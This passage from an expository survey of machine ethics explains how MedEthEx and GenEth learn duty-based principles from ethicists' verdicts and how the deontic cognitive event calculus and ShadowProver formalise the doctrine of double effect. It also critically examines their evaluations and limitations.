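| False rumours have put him off a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| He wrongly believes he is free of cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Depression makes him refuse safe surgery on a growth that has ruined his social life | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

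From these, MedEthEx learned that the worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a large benefit. This principle also settles the other 14 combinations. It gives harm more weight than lost benefit, as Ross did.

The result is appealing, but the problem was small and there were few judges. The team took the correct answers from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a medical advisory system that applies Beauchamp and Childress's principles using a different kind of learning, based on a graph of causal links between the facts of a case.

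### How GenEth represents a dilemma

The designers of MedEthEx fixed its three duties and their ranges before training began. GenEth starts with no duties at all and builds its vocabulary by questioning an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define the parts as follows:

- An **ethically relevant feature** is something like harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, which an action can have or lack to some degree.
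- Each feature brings a **duty** to minimise it or maximise it. A whole number records how far an action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative).
- An **action** is a list of these numbers, one for each duty.
- A **case** is the difference between two actions. Subtracting the worse action's numbers from the better action's gives a positive case, and subtracting the other way round gives a negative case.
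- A **principle** is a set of alternative clauses, each of which puts a lower bound on every difference.

If Δdᵢ is the degree of duty i in action a₁ minus its degree in action a₂, the principle has the form

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Action a₁ is preferable to a₂ if the differences meet every bound in at least one clause. A positive bound requires a₁ to do better on that duty, while a negative bound allows it to do worse by up to that amount.

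The Andersons had earlier tried giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results. They report a proof that linear weights cannot capture how the duties interact. Separate clauses can capture thresholds. In MedEthEx, for example, a large benefit justifies pressing a patient to reconsider a refusal that does no harm if the refusal is not fully autonomous, but a moderate benefit never does.

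### Learning from four verdicts

In *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, Anderson and Anderson apply it to a dilemma about medication. A machine has reminded a patient to take a drug, but the patient has not agreed to take it, and the machine must decide whether to notify an overseer.

The ethicist starts with a case in which missing the dose would harm the patient, and judges that the machine should notify. When asked what makes the difference, the ethicist names harm. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm and assigns a degree of +1 to notifying and −1 to not notifying.

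GenEth then prompts the ethicist for a case with the opposite verdict. The ethicist describes a drug that would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but which the patient doesn't want to take just now. The machine should not notify in this case. The new feature is benefit, and because the better action lacks it, GenEth infers a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejects that, so the program changes it to a duty to maximise benefit. The better action now does worse on the only duty in the case. The program treats this as impossible, so it prompts for another ethically relevant feature. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy, and on reflection decides that it mattered in the first case too.

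The table shows the first two cases and two that the ethicist added later. In the harm column, a positive number means the better action prevents more harm.

| Situation | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose would harm the patient | notify | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| The dose would bring a small benefit | do not notify | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| The dose would bring a considerable benefit | notify | 0 | 4 | −2 |
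| The dose would bring a small benefit, and the patient does not respond at all | notify | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules, turns these verdicts into a principle. For the first two cases, it works like this:

1. GenEth starts with one clause whose bounds are all as low as possible. Every comparison satisfies it, including the two negative cases, (−2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2).
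2. It raises the bounds until the clause excludes the negative cases. A harm bound of −1 excludes the first, and an autonomy bound of −1 excludes the second.
3. The clause still covers the second verdict, but it no longer covers the first, where the difference in autonomy is −2. GenEth therefore adds a new clause and raises its bounds until it covers the missing verdict and neither negative case. A harm bound of 1 is enough.

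The principle at this stage is Δharm ≥ 1, or Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

On a scale from −1 to 1, a considerable benefit gets the same number as a small one, so the second and third cases get identical values but opposite verdicts. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist must resolve it by changing a verdict, naming another feature or widening a range. Here the ethicist widens the range for benefit to run from −2 to 2, which is why the table shows a difference of 4.

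The fourth case contradicts the second in the same way, as the table shows: swapping the actions in the second row gives (0, 2, −2), the numbers in the fourth. This time the ethicist names a new feature, interaction with the patient, which GenEth turns into a duty to maximise. The final principle prefers one action to another if

- Δharm ≥ 1; or
- Δinteraction ≥ 1; or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3; or
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3, Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1.

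In ordinary language, the machine should notify the overseer if missing the dose would harm the patient or deprive them of a considerable benefit, or if the patient doesn't respond. Otherwise it should respect the refusal.

The Andersons call such a principle complete because it covers every positive case, and consistent because it covers no negative one. Both terms apply only to the cases the ethicist entered. The principle's answers about other cases are provisional and depend partly on where the program happened to stop raising the bounds.

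In an example from the 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson trained GenEth on six verdicts about whether a car should take control from its driver. For instance, the car should take over from someone greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason, but not from someone rushing a passenger to hospital. One clause of the resulting principle favours the action that does better by at least 1 on keeping to the speed limit, provided it is no more than 1 worse on preventing harm to people.

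None of the six verdicts concerns mild speeding. If we give mild speeding a degree of −1, compared with the paper's −2 for great speeding, taking control is ahead by 2 on speed, so the clause favours taking control from somebody driving slightly too fast. A clause that required a speed difference of 3 would have fitted all six verdicts equally well and would not have favoured taking over, so the training cases cannot settle which clause is right.

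### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons devised the Ethical Turing Test to find out whether other ethicists would accept the learned principles. It compares the machine's answers to dilemmas with an ethicist's. The test is a form of validation and proves nothing about the program, although the Andersons write that it "verified" the principles.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Seventeen of the dilemmas had been used to train the principles, and the other 11 were new. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with GenEth.

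One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on every question. Anderson and Anderson disclose this and note that perfect agreement was to be expected on the training cases. Two of the other ethicists disagreed on three questions each, one on four and one on seven. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 answers out of 112, or 85%, which is still well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two actions.

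"GenEth: A General Ethical Dilemma Analyzer" also argues that the answers show a consensus on all 28 dilemmas, because a majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on each one. The totals suggest weaker agreement. The 17 dissenting answers were spread over 11 dilemmas, and no dilemma had more than two dissenters, because three of the five ethicists would have been a majority. Six dilemmas therefore had two dissenters and five had one. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outside ethicists must have split evenly on six of the 28 dilemmas.

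Reconsidering treatment was the most contested domain. The Andersons respond that people are unlikely to hand such a sensitive decision to a machine, and they find it encouraging that agreement was clearer in the other three domains.

The overall score also mixes two kinds of evidence. On the training dilemmas, the answers show whether other ethicists share the verdicts that went into the principle. Only the 11 new dilemmas test whether the principle generalises. The Andersons expect to raise the score by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the relevant ethical features. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier to pass, because an ethicist may disagree with GenEth precisely because they think a different feature matters.

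### Robots for eldercare

The Andersons first put a learned principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain that the robot's overseer had to enter when the patient should take a drug, the most harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take, and the same two figures for the good the drug would do. The program used these figures to adjust the degree of each duty as the hours passed, so the ranking of the robot's actions could change while it waited.

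Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran a later version in a simulated and a real robot. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe how the robot chooses an action. It represents its situation as ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" or "refused medication". A decision tree uses these to determine how far each of six possible actions satisfies or violates each of seven duties. A principle with ten clauses then ranks the actions, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one.

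Suppose the robot has a full battery and has reminded a patient to take a drug, and the patient has refused. The table lists the actions in the order the principle ranks them. It leaves out two duties on which every action scores 0.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
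| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning beats notifying because it intrudes less on the patient's autonomy and is no worse in any other respect. It beats charging the battery because one clause prefers an action that scores at least 1 higher on minimising harm, even if it respects the patient's autonomy somewhat less. Liao and colleagues use comparisons like these to generate explanations. The robot's program can report that it rejected charging because warning was available and prevented more harm, and it can cite the clause it applied. GenEth can also trace a clause back to the ethicists' verdicts that produced it, although Liao and colleagues had not yet included this in their explanations.

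The robot can choose badly even with a good principle, because the decision tree could assign the wrong degrees. If the tree gave notifying a −1 for minimising harm instead of a 1, the same principle would rank notifying below looking for another task. The project's ethicist supplied the examples from which the tree was built, so both the principle and the degrees depend on human judgement. The published Ethical Turing Test examined only the principles. The tree plays much the same role as the planner's labels do in the aircraft.

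The perceptions can also be wrong. The basic version treats them all as facts, even when the sensors report both a low battery and a full one. Liao and colleagues add a layer of reasoning that resolves some of these conflicts. In their example, the robot also perceives that the battery is abnormal, so the program rejects the report of a full charge and keeps the other.

### Why ask ethicists?

The Andersons' method depends on ethicists agreeing, and some people think there are no correct answers in ethics to agree on. The Andersons reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases, both on what matters and on what to do, even where they disagree about theory. They expect agreement to be especially common in the areas where autonomous machines will work, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. The Andersons hold that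 a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

This last rule is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to follow consistently. The outside ethicists split evenly on six of the test dilemmas, and it isn't clear whether that should stop a machine from deciding them. A machine also can't always abstain, because a robot that takes no action when a patient refuses a drug has in effect decided not to notify anyone.

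It is also unclear who counts as an expert. The papers on MedEthEx and GenEth give no rule for choosing ethicists, and a hospital chaplain, a patients' advocate and an academic philosopher might answer the treatment questions differently. The Andersons' replies mostly address whether ethicists agree, not whose agreement should count. Their project website, Machine Ethics, lists work since 2020 on incorporating public opinion in policy decisions, so the group has also looked beyond expert judgement.

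GenEth starts with no features of its own, which the Andersons say reduces bias. But in the medication dilemma, the ethicist supplied every feature, and named autonomy and interaction only when the program could not otherwise reconcile the verdicts. An ethicist might never consider privacy, although notifying an overseer discloses that the patient has refused a drug. GenEth would then run without that feature unless somebody entered a case in which privacy changed the verdict. The Andersons reply that contradictions between cases reveal missing features and that users can add them at any time. This works, as the medication example shows, but only if someone enters a case that exposes the contradiction.

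GenEth can also help when ethicists disagree. Because they have to state features, degrees and verdicts separately, they can see whether they disagree about what is at stake, how much of it is at stake or how much weight it deserves. An argument about whether to notify might turn out to be about how harmful the missed dose is, which a doctor could settle.

Even complete agreement doesn't show that a verdict is correct, since experts can share a mistake. The Andersons rejected utilitarianism partly because its verdicts conflict with ethicists' intuitions. A utilitarian could reply that those intuitions are what is in question, and that a program trained on them will inherit any errors in them. The Andersons describe the consensus as revisable, and this is probably their best answer, because ethicists can then correct a verdict and retrain the program. Current expert opinion seems a reasonable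 standard for a robot that reminds people to take their pills, and passing the test shows that a principle comes close to that standard.

### Preferences that form a circle

Even if the ethicists judge every case correctly, the principle can still fail to rank the robot's options, and the robot needs a ranking whenever it has more than two.

Part of the problem can arise with only two actions. In the driving example, one clause favours whichever action does better on staying in lane, and another favours whichever does better on preventing a collision. If a driver is about to swerve around an object and the car takes control, the car will stay in its lane and hit the object. The first clause therefore favours taking control, and the second favours letting the driver swerve. The six training verdicts include no such conflict, so the principle is consistent with all of them. Liao and colleagues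 treat a two-way preference like this as a tie, so the principle gives no reason to choose either action. Most people would want the driver to swerve if the other lane was clear, and GenEth would learn this preference from one more verdict.

Circles of three are harder to notice. The following example is constructed for illustration and does not come from the Andersons' papers. Take two duties, doing good (duty 1) and avoiding harm (duty 2), and a principle that prefers a to b if

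(Δ1 ≥ 1 and Δ2 ≥ −1) or (Δ1 ≥ −2 and Δ2 ≥ 2)

The first clause allows a small loss on avoiding harm in exchange for doing more good. The second allows a loss of up to 2 on doing good in exchange for a large gain on avoiding harm. Both seem reasonable. Now compare three actions, with degrees (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0):

- (1, 1) beats (0, 2), because the difference is (1, −1), which satisfies the first clause.
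- (2, 0) beats (1, 1), because the difference is again (1, −1).
- (0, 2) beats (2, 0), because the difference is (−2, 2), which satisfies the second clause.

None of these preferences holds in reverse, so there are no ties, and every action loses to another. If a program goes through a list of the actions and keeps the better of each pair it compares, its choice depends on the order of the list. If the order is (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), it ends with (2, 0). If the order is (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2), it ends with (0, 2).

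Two verdicts are enough to produce this circle. Suppose an ethicist judges that (1, 1) is better than (0, 2), and that (0, 2) is better than (2, 0). GenEth must then prefer (2, 0) to (1, 1), because it works only with differences, and (2, 0) differs from (1, 1) exactly as (1, 1) differs from (0, 2). Any principle in GenEth's form that fits both verdicts will contain the circle. The program would not report a contradiction, because it checks for identical cases with opposite verdicts, and these cases are not identical.

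Fixed weights could never produce such a circle, because they give each action a single total and totals can always be put in order. The Andersons wanted more flexibility than fixed weights allow, so somebody has to check for circles. The Ethical Turing Test can't do this if each question compares only two actions.

In 2006, Anderson and colleagues left open whether the relationships between duties were transitive, meaning that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. They gave this uncertainty as a reason for using inductive logic programming. The earlier GenEth paper states that the preference relation is transitive and can therefore be used to sort actions. The 2014 and 2015 papers state that a principle can define a transitive relation. None of these papers proves transitivity, and fitting the training cases does not guarantee it. Liao and colleagues deal with two-way ties but do not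 discuss longer cycles.

The ten-clause principle they publish for the eldercare robot does allow one. Another constructed example uses three actions that differ only in how ready they keep the robot and how much good they do the patient:

| Action | Stay ready | Do good |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 2 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Keep helping as the battery runs down | −2 | 1 |

Under one clause, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on doing good and no more than 3 lower on readiness. Waiting is therefore preferable to charging, and helping is preferable to waiting. Under another clause, an action is preferable if it scores at least 3 higher on readiness and no more than 2 lower on doing good. Charging is therefore preferable to helping, and no clause reverses any of the three preferences.

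The degrees for charging match those that Liao and colleagues give for a low battery, but the degrees for the other two actions are invented, so the real robot may never face this choice. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations, with six actions in each, so a program could easily run the decision tree on all of them and look for circular preferences among the actions. This would require no further judgements from ethicists. Liao and colleagues report no such search.

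## The deontic cognitive event calculus: proving that an action is permissible

The aircraft agent and the Andersons' eldercare robot compare their options by the concerns or duties at stake, without considering what the machine intends. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, think that intentions matter too. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2017) describes two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog. The cars have the same options and the same utilities (scores for how good each outcome is), but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count hitting the dog as impermissible for that car and permissible for the other.

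Checking outcomes alone cannot distinguish these cars. Distinguishing them requires statements about what a machine intends, and often about what it knows, believes and ought to do. The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is a logic for making such statements and drawing conclusions from them. "Deontic" refers to obligation and "cognitive" to states such as belief and intention. The event calculus is an older logical language for describing when events happen and which facts they make true or false.

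In one of its earlier uses of the calculus, the group defined akrasia, which means giving in to a temptation to act against one's own moral judgement. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduce the definition in a set of lecture slides, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. Suppose a military robot believes that it ought to spare a prisoner but desires to shoot him. It knows that it can't do both, shoots him because of the desire, and later believes that it should have spared him. To describe this case, a logic needs to represent belief, desire, knowledge and obligation together, each tied to a particular time.

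### Why ordinary logic goes wrong

The standard logic of objects, properties and the words "every" and "some" is first-order logic. A programmer might be tempted to add knowledge to it as one more relation, K, between an agent and a statement. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show what goes wrong with a short murder mystery about an agent *a*:

1. K(*a*, Killer(owner(knife))): the agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
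2. ¬K(*a*, Killer(Moe)): the agent does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife): Moe owns the knife.

All three lines can be true, because the agent may not know whose knife it is. But first-order logic lets us replace any name with another name for the same thing. If we replace "owner(knife)" with "Moe" in line 1, we get K(*a*, Killer(Moe)), which contradicts line 2. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine reasoning this way could "prove" that any act was permissible.

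First-order logic is extensional, meaning that swapping two names for the same thing never changes whether a sentence is true. Knowledge, belief and intention are intensional because they depend on how the agent thinks of a thing. DCEC therefore adds operators for them and restricts swapping names inside those operators. This makes it a quantified modal logic.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, list what else a logic for ethics requires. It must assign a time to each mental state, because the agent's intention when it acted is what counts. It must allow an agent to have beliefs about itself as itself. It also needs quantifiers such as "every" to compare actions by their consequences. They want the prover to explain its reasoning and find the most ethical action, as well as check a proposed action.

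### The language and its rules

Every term in DCEC has a sort, which works like a type in a programming language. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, fluents and action types. A fluent is a condition that can change over time, such as a door being open. An action type is an action in the abstract, such as opening a door, and it becomes an event when a particular agent does it. The table lists the most important expressions.

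| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| happens(e, t) | event e happens at moment t |
| Holds(f, t) | fluent f is true at t |
| initiates(e, f, t) | event e makes f true at t |
| terminates(e, f, t) | event e makes f false at t |
| K(a, t, φ) | agent a knows φ at t |
| B(a, t, φ) | agent a believes φ at t |
| I(a, t, φ) | agent a intends φ at t |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, agent a ought to see to χ if φ is the case |

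The calculus also has operators for desire, perception, communication and common knowledge. All its operators can nest, so it can express that one agent knows what another believes. The obligation operator takes a condition φ as well as a duty χ because simpler deontic logics, in which "ought" has no condition, run into well-known contradictions. We forbid an action by writing an obligation not to do it.

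Inference rules give the operators their meaning. Three of them do much of the work:

- **B(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ, t₁ ≤ t₂ ⟹ B(a, t₂, φ).** If an agent believes the statements in Γ and φ follows from them, the agent believes φ from then on. Knowledge has a matching rule.
- **K(a, t, φ) ⟹ φ.** Whatever an agent knows is true.
- **B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)), O(a, t, φ, χ) ⟹ K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)).** If an agent believes that φ is the case, and correctly believes that it ought to see to χ in that case, then it knows that it intends χ.

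Suppose a robot believes that a patient has fallen, and correctly believes that it ought to call a nurse when a patient falls. The third rule implies that the robot knows it intends to call a nurse, and the second rule then implies that it does intend to.

These rules describe idealised agents. No human believes everything that follows from her beliefs, though the authors think that deliberate actors such as organisations come closer to doing so. Other idealisations matter more for a robot with imperfect sensors. In DCEC, perception leads to knowledge and knowledge is always true, so a robot modelled this way never misperceives anything. Its builders would have to enter doubtful sensor readings as beliefs rather than knowledge.

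But beliefs never lapse under the first rule. If the robot mistakes a coat for a fallen patient and then learns its mistake, it believes both that somebody was on the floor and that nobody was. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so by the same rule the robot now believes every statement. None of the rules in the 2017 paper withdraws a belief, and a working robot would need some way to do so. Under another rule, if an agent intends an action, it follows that the agent perceives the action happening. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* that this rule does not account for agents that fail to carry out their intentions, such as an aircraft whose brakes have failed.

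### How the prover uses shadowing

The Rensselaer group wanted to use a first-order prover because programmers have spent decades making such provers fast. They rejected treating the modal operators as ordinary relations, which is quick but leads to the contradiction about the knife. They also rejected describing all the rules of the modal logic inside first-order logic, which is accurate but, in their experience, "excruciatingly slow".

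Their own program, ShadowProver, replaces each modal formula with a new symbol with no internal structure, a step they call shadowing. In the murder mystery, K(*a*, Killer(owner(knife))) might become *p*, and K(*a*, Killer(Moe)) might become *q*. ShadowProver then passes the result to SNARK, a first-order prover. SNARK can still swap "Moe" and "owner(knife)" in other formulas, but neither name appears in *p* or *q*, so it can't derive either from the other.

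Shadowing also hides information that a proof may need, so ShadowProver alternates between SNARK and the modal rules. Govindarajulu and colleagues give a small example in which John believes he is happy and believes he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes he is happy and smiling. The procedure they sketch would handle it roughly like this:

1. ShadowProver turns the two assumptions into *p* and *q* and the goal into *r*. SNARK can't derive *r* from *p* and *q*.
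2. ShadowProver reasons inside John's beliefs, where "happy and smiling" follows from "happy" and "smiling". It adds the formula that John believes both.
3. It shadows everything again. The new formula becomes *r*, so SNARK reaches the goal.

If a round adds nothing new, the program reports failure.

As of 2019, the group had not yet proved that this procedure is sound, meaning that everything it proves follows from the rules, or complete, meaning that it finds every proof. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound prover could certify a forbidden act. The risk is smaller if someone checks the proof separately, since checking each step is much easier than finding the proof.

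The group does not expect a robot to construct a proof for every decision. In the architecture on Bringsjord and Giancola's slides, fast and shallow processing first checks whether a situation needs ethical deliberation. If it does, the system looks for a similar past case, and it uses DCEC only if the analogy gives no confident answer. This saves time, but DCEC proofs then give no assurance about the decisions the faster layers make.

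### The doctrine of double effect

The calculus is only a language, so somebody has to supply an ethical principle. The 2017 paper uses the doctrine of double effect, which concerns actions that have both good and bad effects. The doctrine allows such an action if the action is not itself forbidden, the benefit clearly outweighs the harm, the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones, and the harm is not the means of achieving the good. People have long used it to justify killing in self-defence and in war. Another team has formalised the doctrine for a smart home.

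Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that the doctrine of double effect does not depend on resolving disputes between ethical theories. They cite experiments in which people of varied backgrounds made choices that fitted it, and note that criminal law also considers intention. But they cite a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which found that people judge the same dilemma differently when a robot is deciding. They take this finding as a reason to model the doctrine rigorously. It also weakens the case for assuming that, because people follow the doctrine, they want robots to follow it too.

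To make the doctrine precise, let Γ be everything the builders have written down about the world, σ the situation, α the action, and H the time up to which effects count. A utility function μ gives each fluent a score at each moment. The action complies if it meets these conditions:

- **F₁, the action is not forbidden.** Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove".
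- **F₂, the net benefit exceeds a threshold γ.** At each moment from t + 1 to H, we add up the utilities of the fluents that the action starts and subtract those of the fluents that it ends. The total over all the moments must be greater than γ.
- **F₃ₐ, the agent intends some good effect.** F₂ must still hold if we ignore the other good effects.
- **F₃ᵦ, the agent intends no bad effect.** Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for every bad fluent f that the action starts, and similarly for every good fluent that it ends.
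- **F₄, the harm is not a means to the good.** Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(f₁, t₁), Holds(f₂, t₂)) for every bad fluent f₁ and good fluent f₂, with matching conditions for fluents that stop holding.

The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". To find out whether a harm is a means to some benefit, we delete from Γ every formula that mentions anything involved in the harm. If the benefit then no longer comes about, the harm was a means to it. The printed versions of F₁ and the definition of ▷ seem to contain errors (an extra negation sign and a subtraction of the wrong set), so this account follows the explanations given in words.

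### The switch and the push

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P₁ and P₂, who cannot move in time. In the switch version, the agent can divert the trolley to track 2, where it will kill a third person, P₃. In the push version, there is no switch, but the agent can push P₃ onto track 1, which will kill P₃ and stop the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

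| Clause | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| F₁, not forbidden | met: Γ contains no prohibition on switching | met: Γ contains no prohibition on pushing |
| F₂, net benefit | met: two deaths prevented, one caused | met: two deaths prevented, one caused |
| F₃ₐ, intends some good | met: the agent intends that P₁ and P₂ live | met: the agent intends that P₁ and P₂ live |
| F₃ᵦ, intends no harm | met: no proof that it intends P₃'s death | met: no proof that it intends P₃'s death |
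| F₄, harm not a means | met: without P₃, the trolley still changes track | not met: without P₃, nothing stops the trolley |
| Verdict | permissible | does not comply |

The two versions differ only in F₄, and the verdicts match most people's. The switch version used 39 formulas and the push version 38. Simulating the consequences in the event calculus took 1.116 seconds for switching, 0.801 seconds for pushing, and about 0.6 seconds for doing nothing in each version. ShadowProver checked F₁, F₃ₐ and F₃ᵦ for both versions in a total of 0.57 seconds. It took another 0.49 seconds to show that switching meets F₄ and 0.055 seconds to show that pushing does not.

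The paper doesn't give the sum for F₂. If we count the two prevented deaths as bad fluents that the action ends, each moment contributes −1 − (−2) = 1, which is above the threshold however far ahead the agent looks. The doctrine requires benefits that clearly outweigh the harm, but with these settings killing four people to save five would also meet F₂, because the difference is again 1. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how far the benefit must exceed the harm.

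The test for means also has a problem when the same person is both harmed and helped. It works in the trolley cases because the person harmed is not one of the people saved. Suppose a drug cures a patient but makes her feel sick. The harm involves the patient, so the test deletes every formula about her, including those about her cure. The sickness then counts as a means to the cure, and F₄ rules the drug out. The authors call their definition "far from perfect" and recognise that it becomes less intuitive when the harm and the benefit share an object.

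The same difficulty arises when a robot damages itself while pulling someone out of a fire, because deleting every formula about the robot also deletes the rescue. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a later version of the doctrine that may help with this case. It was meant to permit self-sacrifice, which the original doctrine can't account for, so it allows harm to be a means if the agent knows that the harm affects only itself.

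### Triple effect and the missing fifth condition

Some philosophers think the ban on harmful means is too strict. In one variant of the switch case, the side track loops back, so the trolley would still reach the group if it did not hit the person on the loop. That person's death is part of what saves the others, yet many people still think it is permissible to switch. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to account for cases like this. It allows harm to help cause the good as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

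Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat triple effect as a weaker doctrine, to which their version adds F₄. But in their simulations, pushing P₃ fails only F₄, so dropping F₄ to allow switching in the loop case would also allow the push, which most people reject. To separate the two cases, the builders would need a better account of when an agent intends harm. F₃ᵦ can't provide that account here, because it only checks for a proof of the intention, and nothing in Γ would yield one.

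The informal doctrine in the 2017 paper has a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to perform the harmful action. The formal version omits it because it requires reasoning about situations that did not arise. In their paper on counterfactuals, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord split it into two conditions: the agent desires that the situation were different, and it believes that it would not perform the action in a different situation. To prove "if φ were true, ψ would be true", their system looks for a set of known statements that is consistent with φ and, together with φ, implies ψ.

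### Building a compliant system or checking an existing one

Engineers can use the doctrine to build a logic-based system that complies from the start, or they can add a checking layer to an existing system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that the existing system could use any architecture, including a deep neural network, provided the checker can find out at any moment what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. They call this a grey-box requirement. A black box that only takes in observations and produces actions can't be checked. Asking it to report its intentions doesn't help, because the checker would then depend on the report being accurate.

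One objection is that a checker could infer a system's intentions from its utilities, since a system presumably intends whatever it values most. The paper replies that winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they don't expect to succeed. It suggests that intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, but leaves open how the two combine. This answers the objection, but it means that nobody yet has a general method for inferring the intentions of a system that does not state them.

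They sketch a layer for two kinds of system. The easier one is a classical planner, because its programmer gives it an explicit goal that can serve as its intention. They suggest treating one effect as a means to another if an earlier step in the plan requires the first and a later step produces the second. This test is rather crude, because if a robot delivers medicine to one room and then a meal to another, anything it needed for the medicine counts as a means to delivering the meal.

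The other sketch concerns a system that maximises reward under uncertainty. Such a system usually treats each state of the world as a single unit, so its designers would first have to split states into parts to separate good effects from bad ones. They would also have to add goals to represent intentions. The paper presents both sketches as preliminary.

Bringsjord and Giancola claim more broadly in their slides that engineers could describe any module in formal logic, even a neural network, because first-order theorem proving can simulate any computation. This is true in principle, but a description of every calculation in a network would not identify which internal state is an intention, and F₃ₐ and F₃ᵦ both depend on knowing that.

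### When the prover finds no proof

DCEC contains first-order logic, which is undecidable, so DCEC is undecidable too. This means no program can determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but may never end if none does. A prover that has run for an hour without proving that an act is permissible might still find a proof, so its lack of success does not show that the act is impermissible.

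F₂, F₃ₐ and F₄ require a proof, so if the prover gives up too early, the machine withholds approval from an act that may be permissible. F₁ and F₃ᵦ require that there be no proof, which makes giving up too early more dangerous. Suppose a robot must not enter an occupied ward, and it needs a long chain of reasoning from the staff rota and the patient list to conclude that the ward is occupied. If the prover runs out of time, it finds no prohibition, and the robot may go in. The robot may also go in if its builders forgot to write the prohibition down.

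Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that undecidability will cause efficiency problems. They suggest keeping a library of common proof patterns, and they are "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software or formalise physics routinely overcome the same difficulty. This is a good reply for engineers checking a design in advance, who can wait or rewrite the axioms, but it is less reassuring for a robot in a trolley problem, which needs an answer in time to act.

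In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, a later application from the same group, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose an AI that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical. Its default is more cautious at one step, because a prohibition stands unless the AI proves that double effect overrides it. In the first simulation, the AI proves that the shooting is forbidden, finds no proof of an override, and locks the gun. In the second, it proves that double effect allows police officers to shoot the attacker, so it leaves their guns unlocked. On a laptop, ShadowProver took less than a second in the first case and three seconds in the second.

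Once the AI has proved the prohibition, the gun stays locked if the search for a justification fails. This is a sensible default for an attacker's rifle, though it could also lock out an officer whose justification takes too long to prove. If the AI fails to prove the prohibition, nothing in the described procedure locks the gun.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even a completed proof depends on what the builders wrote in Γ. For the trolley, they supplied the layout of the tracks, the utilities and the threshold. They also supplied an obligation to save P₁ and P₂, and the prover used the rule about duties and intentions to derive the agent's intention from it. They would rather have derived this obligation from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects whom to save. The 2017 version can't represent uncertainty, so it can't express a chance that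 the trolley will hit P₃.

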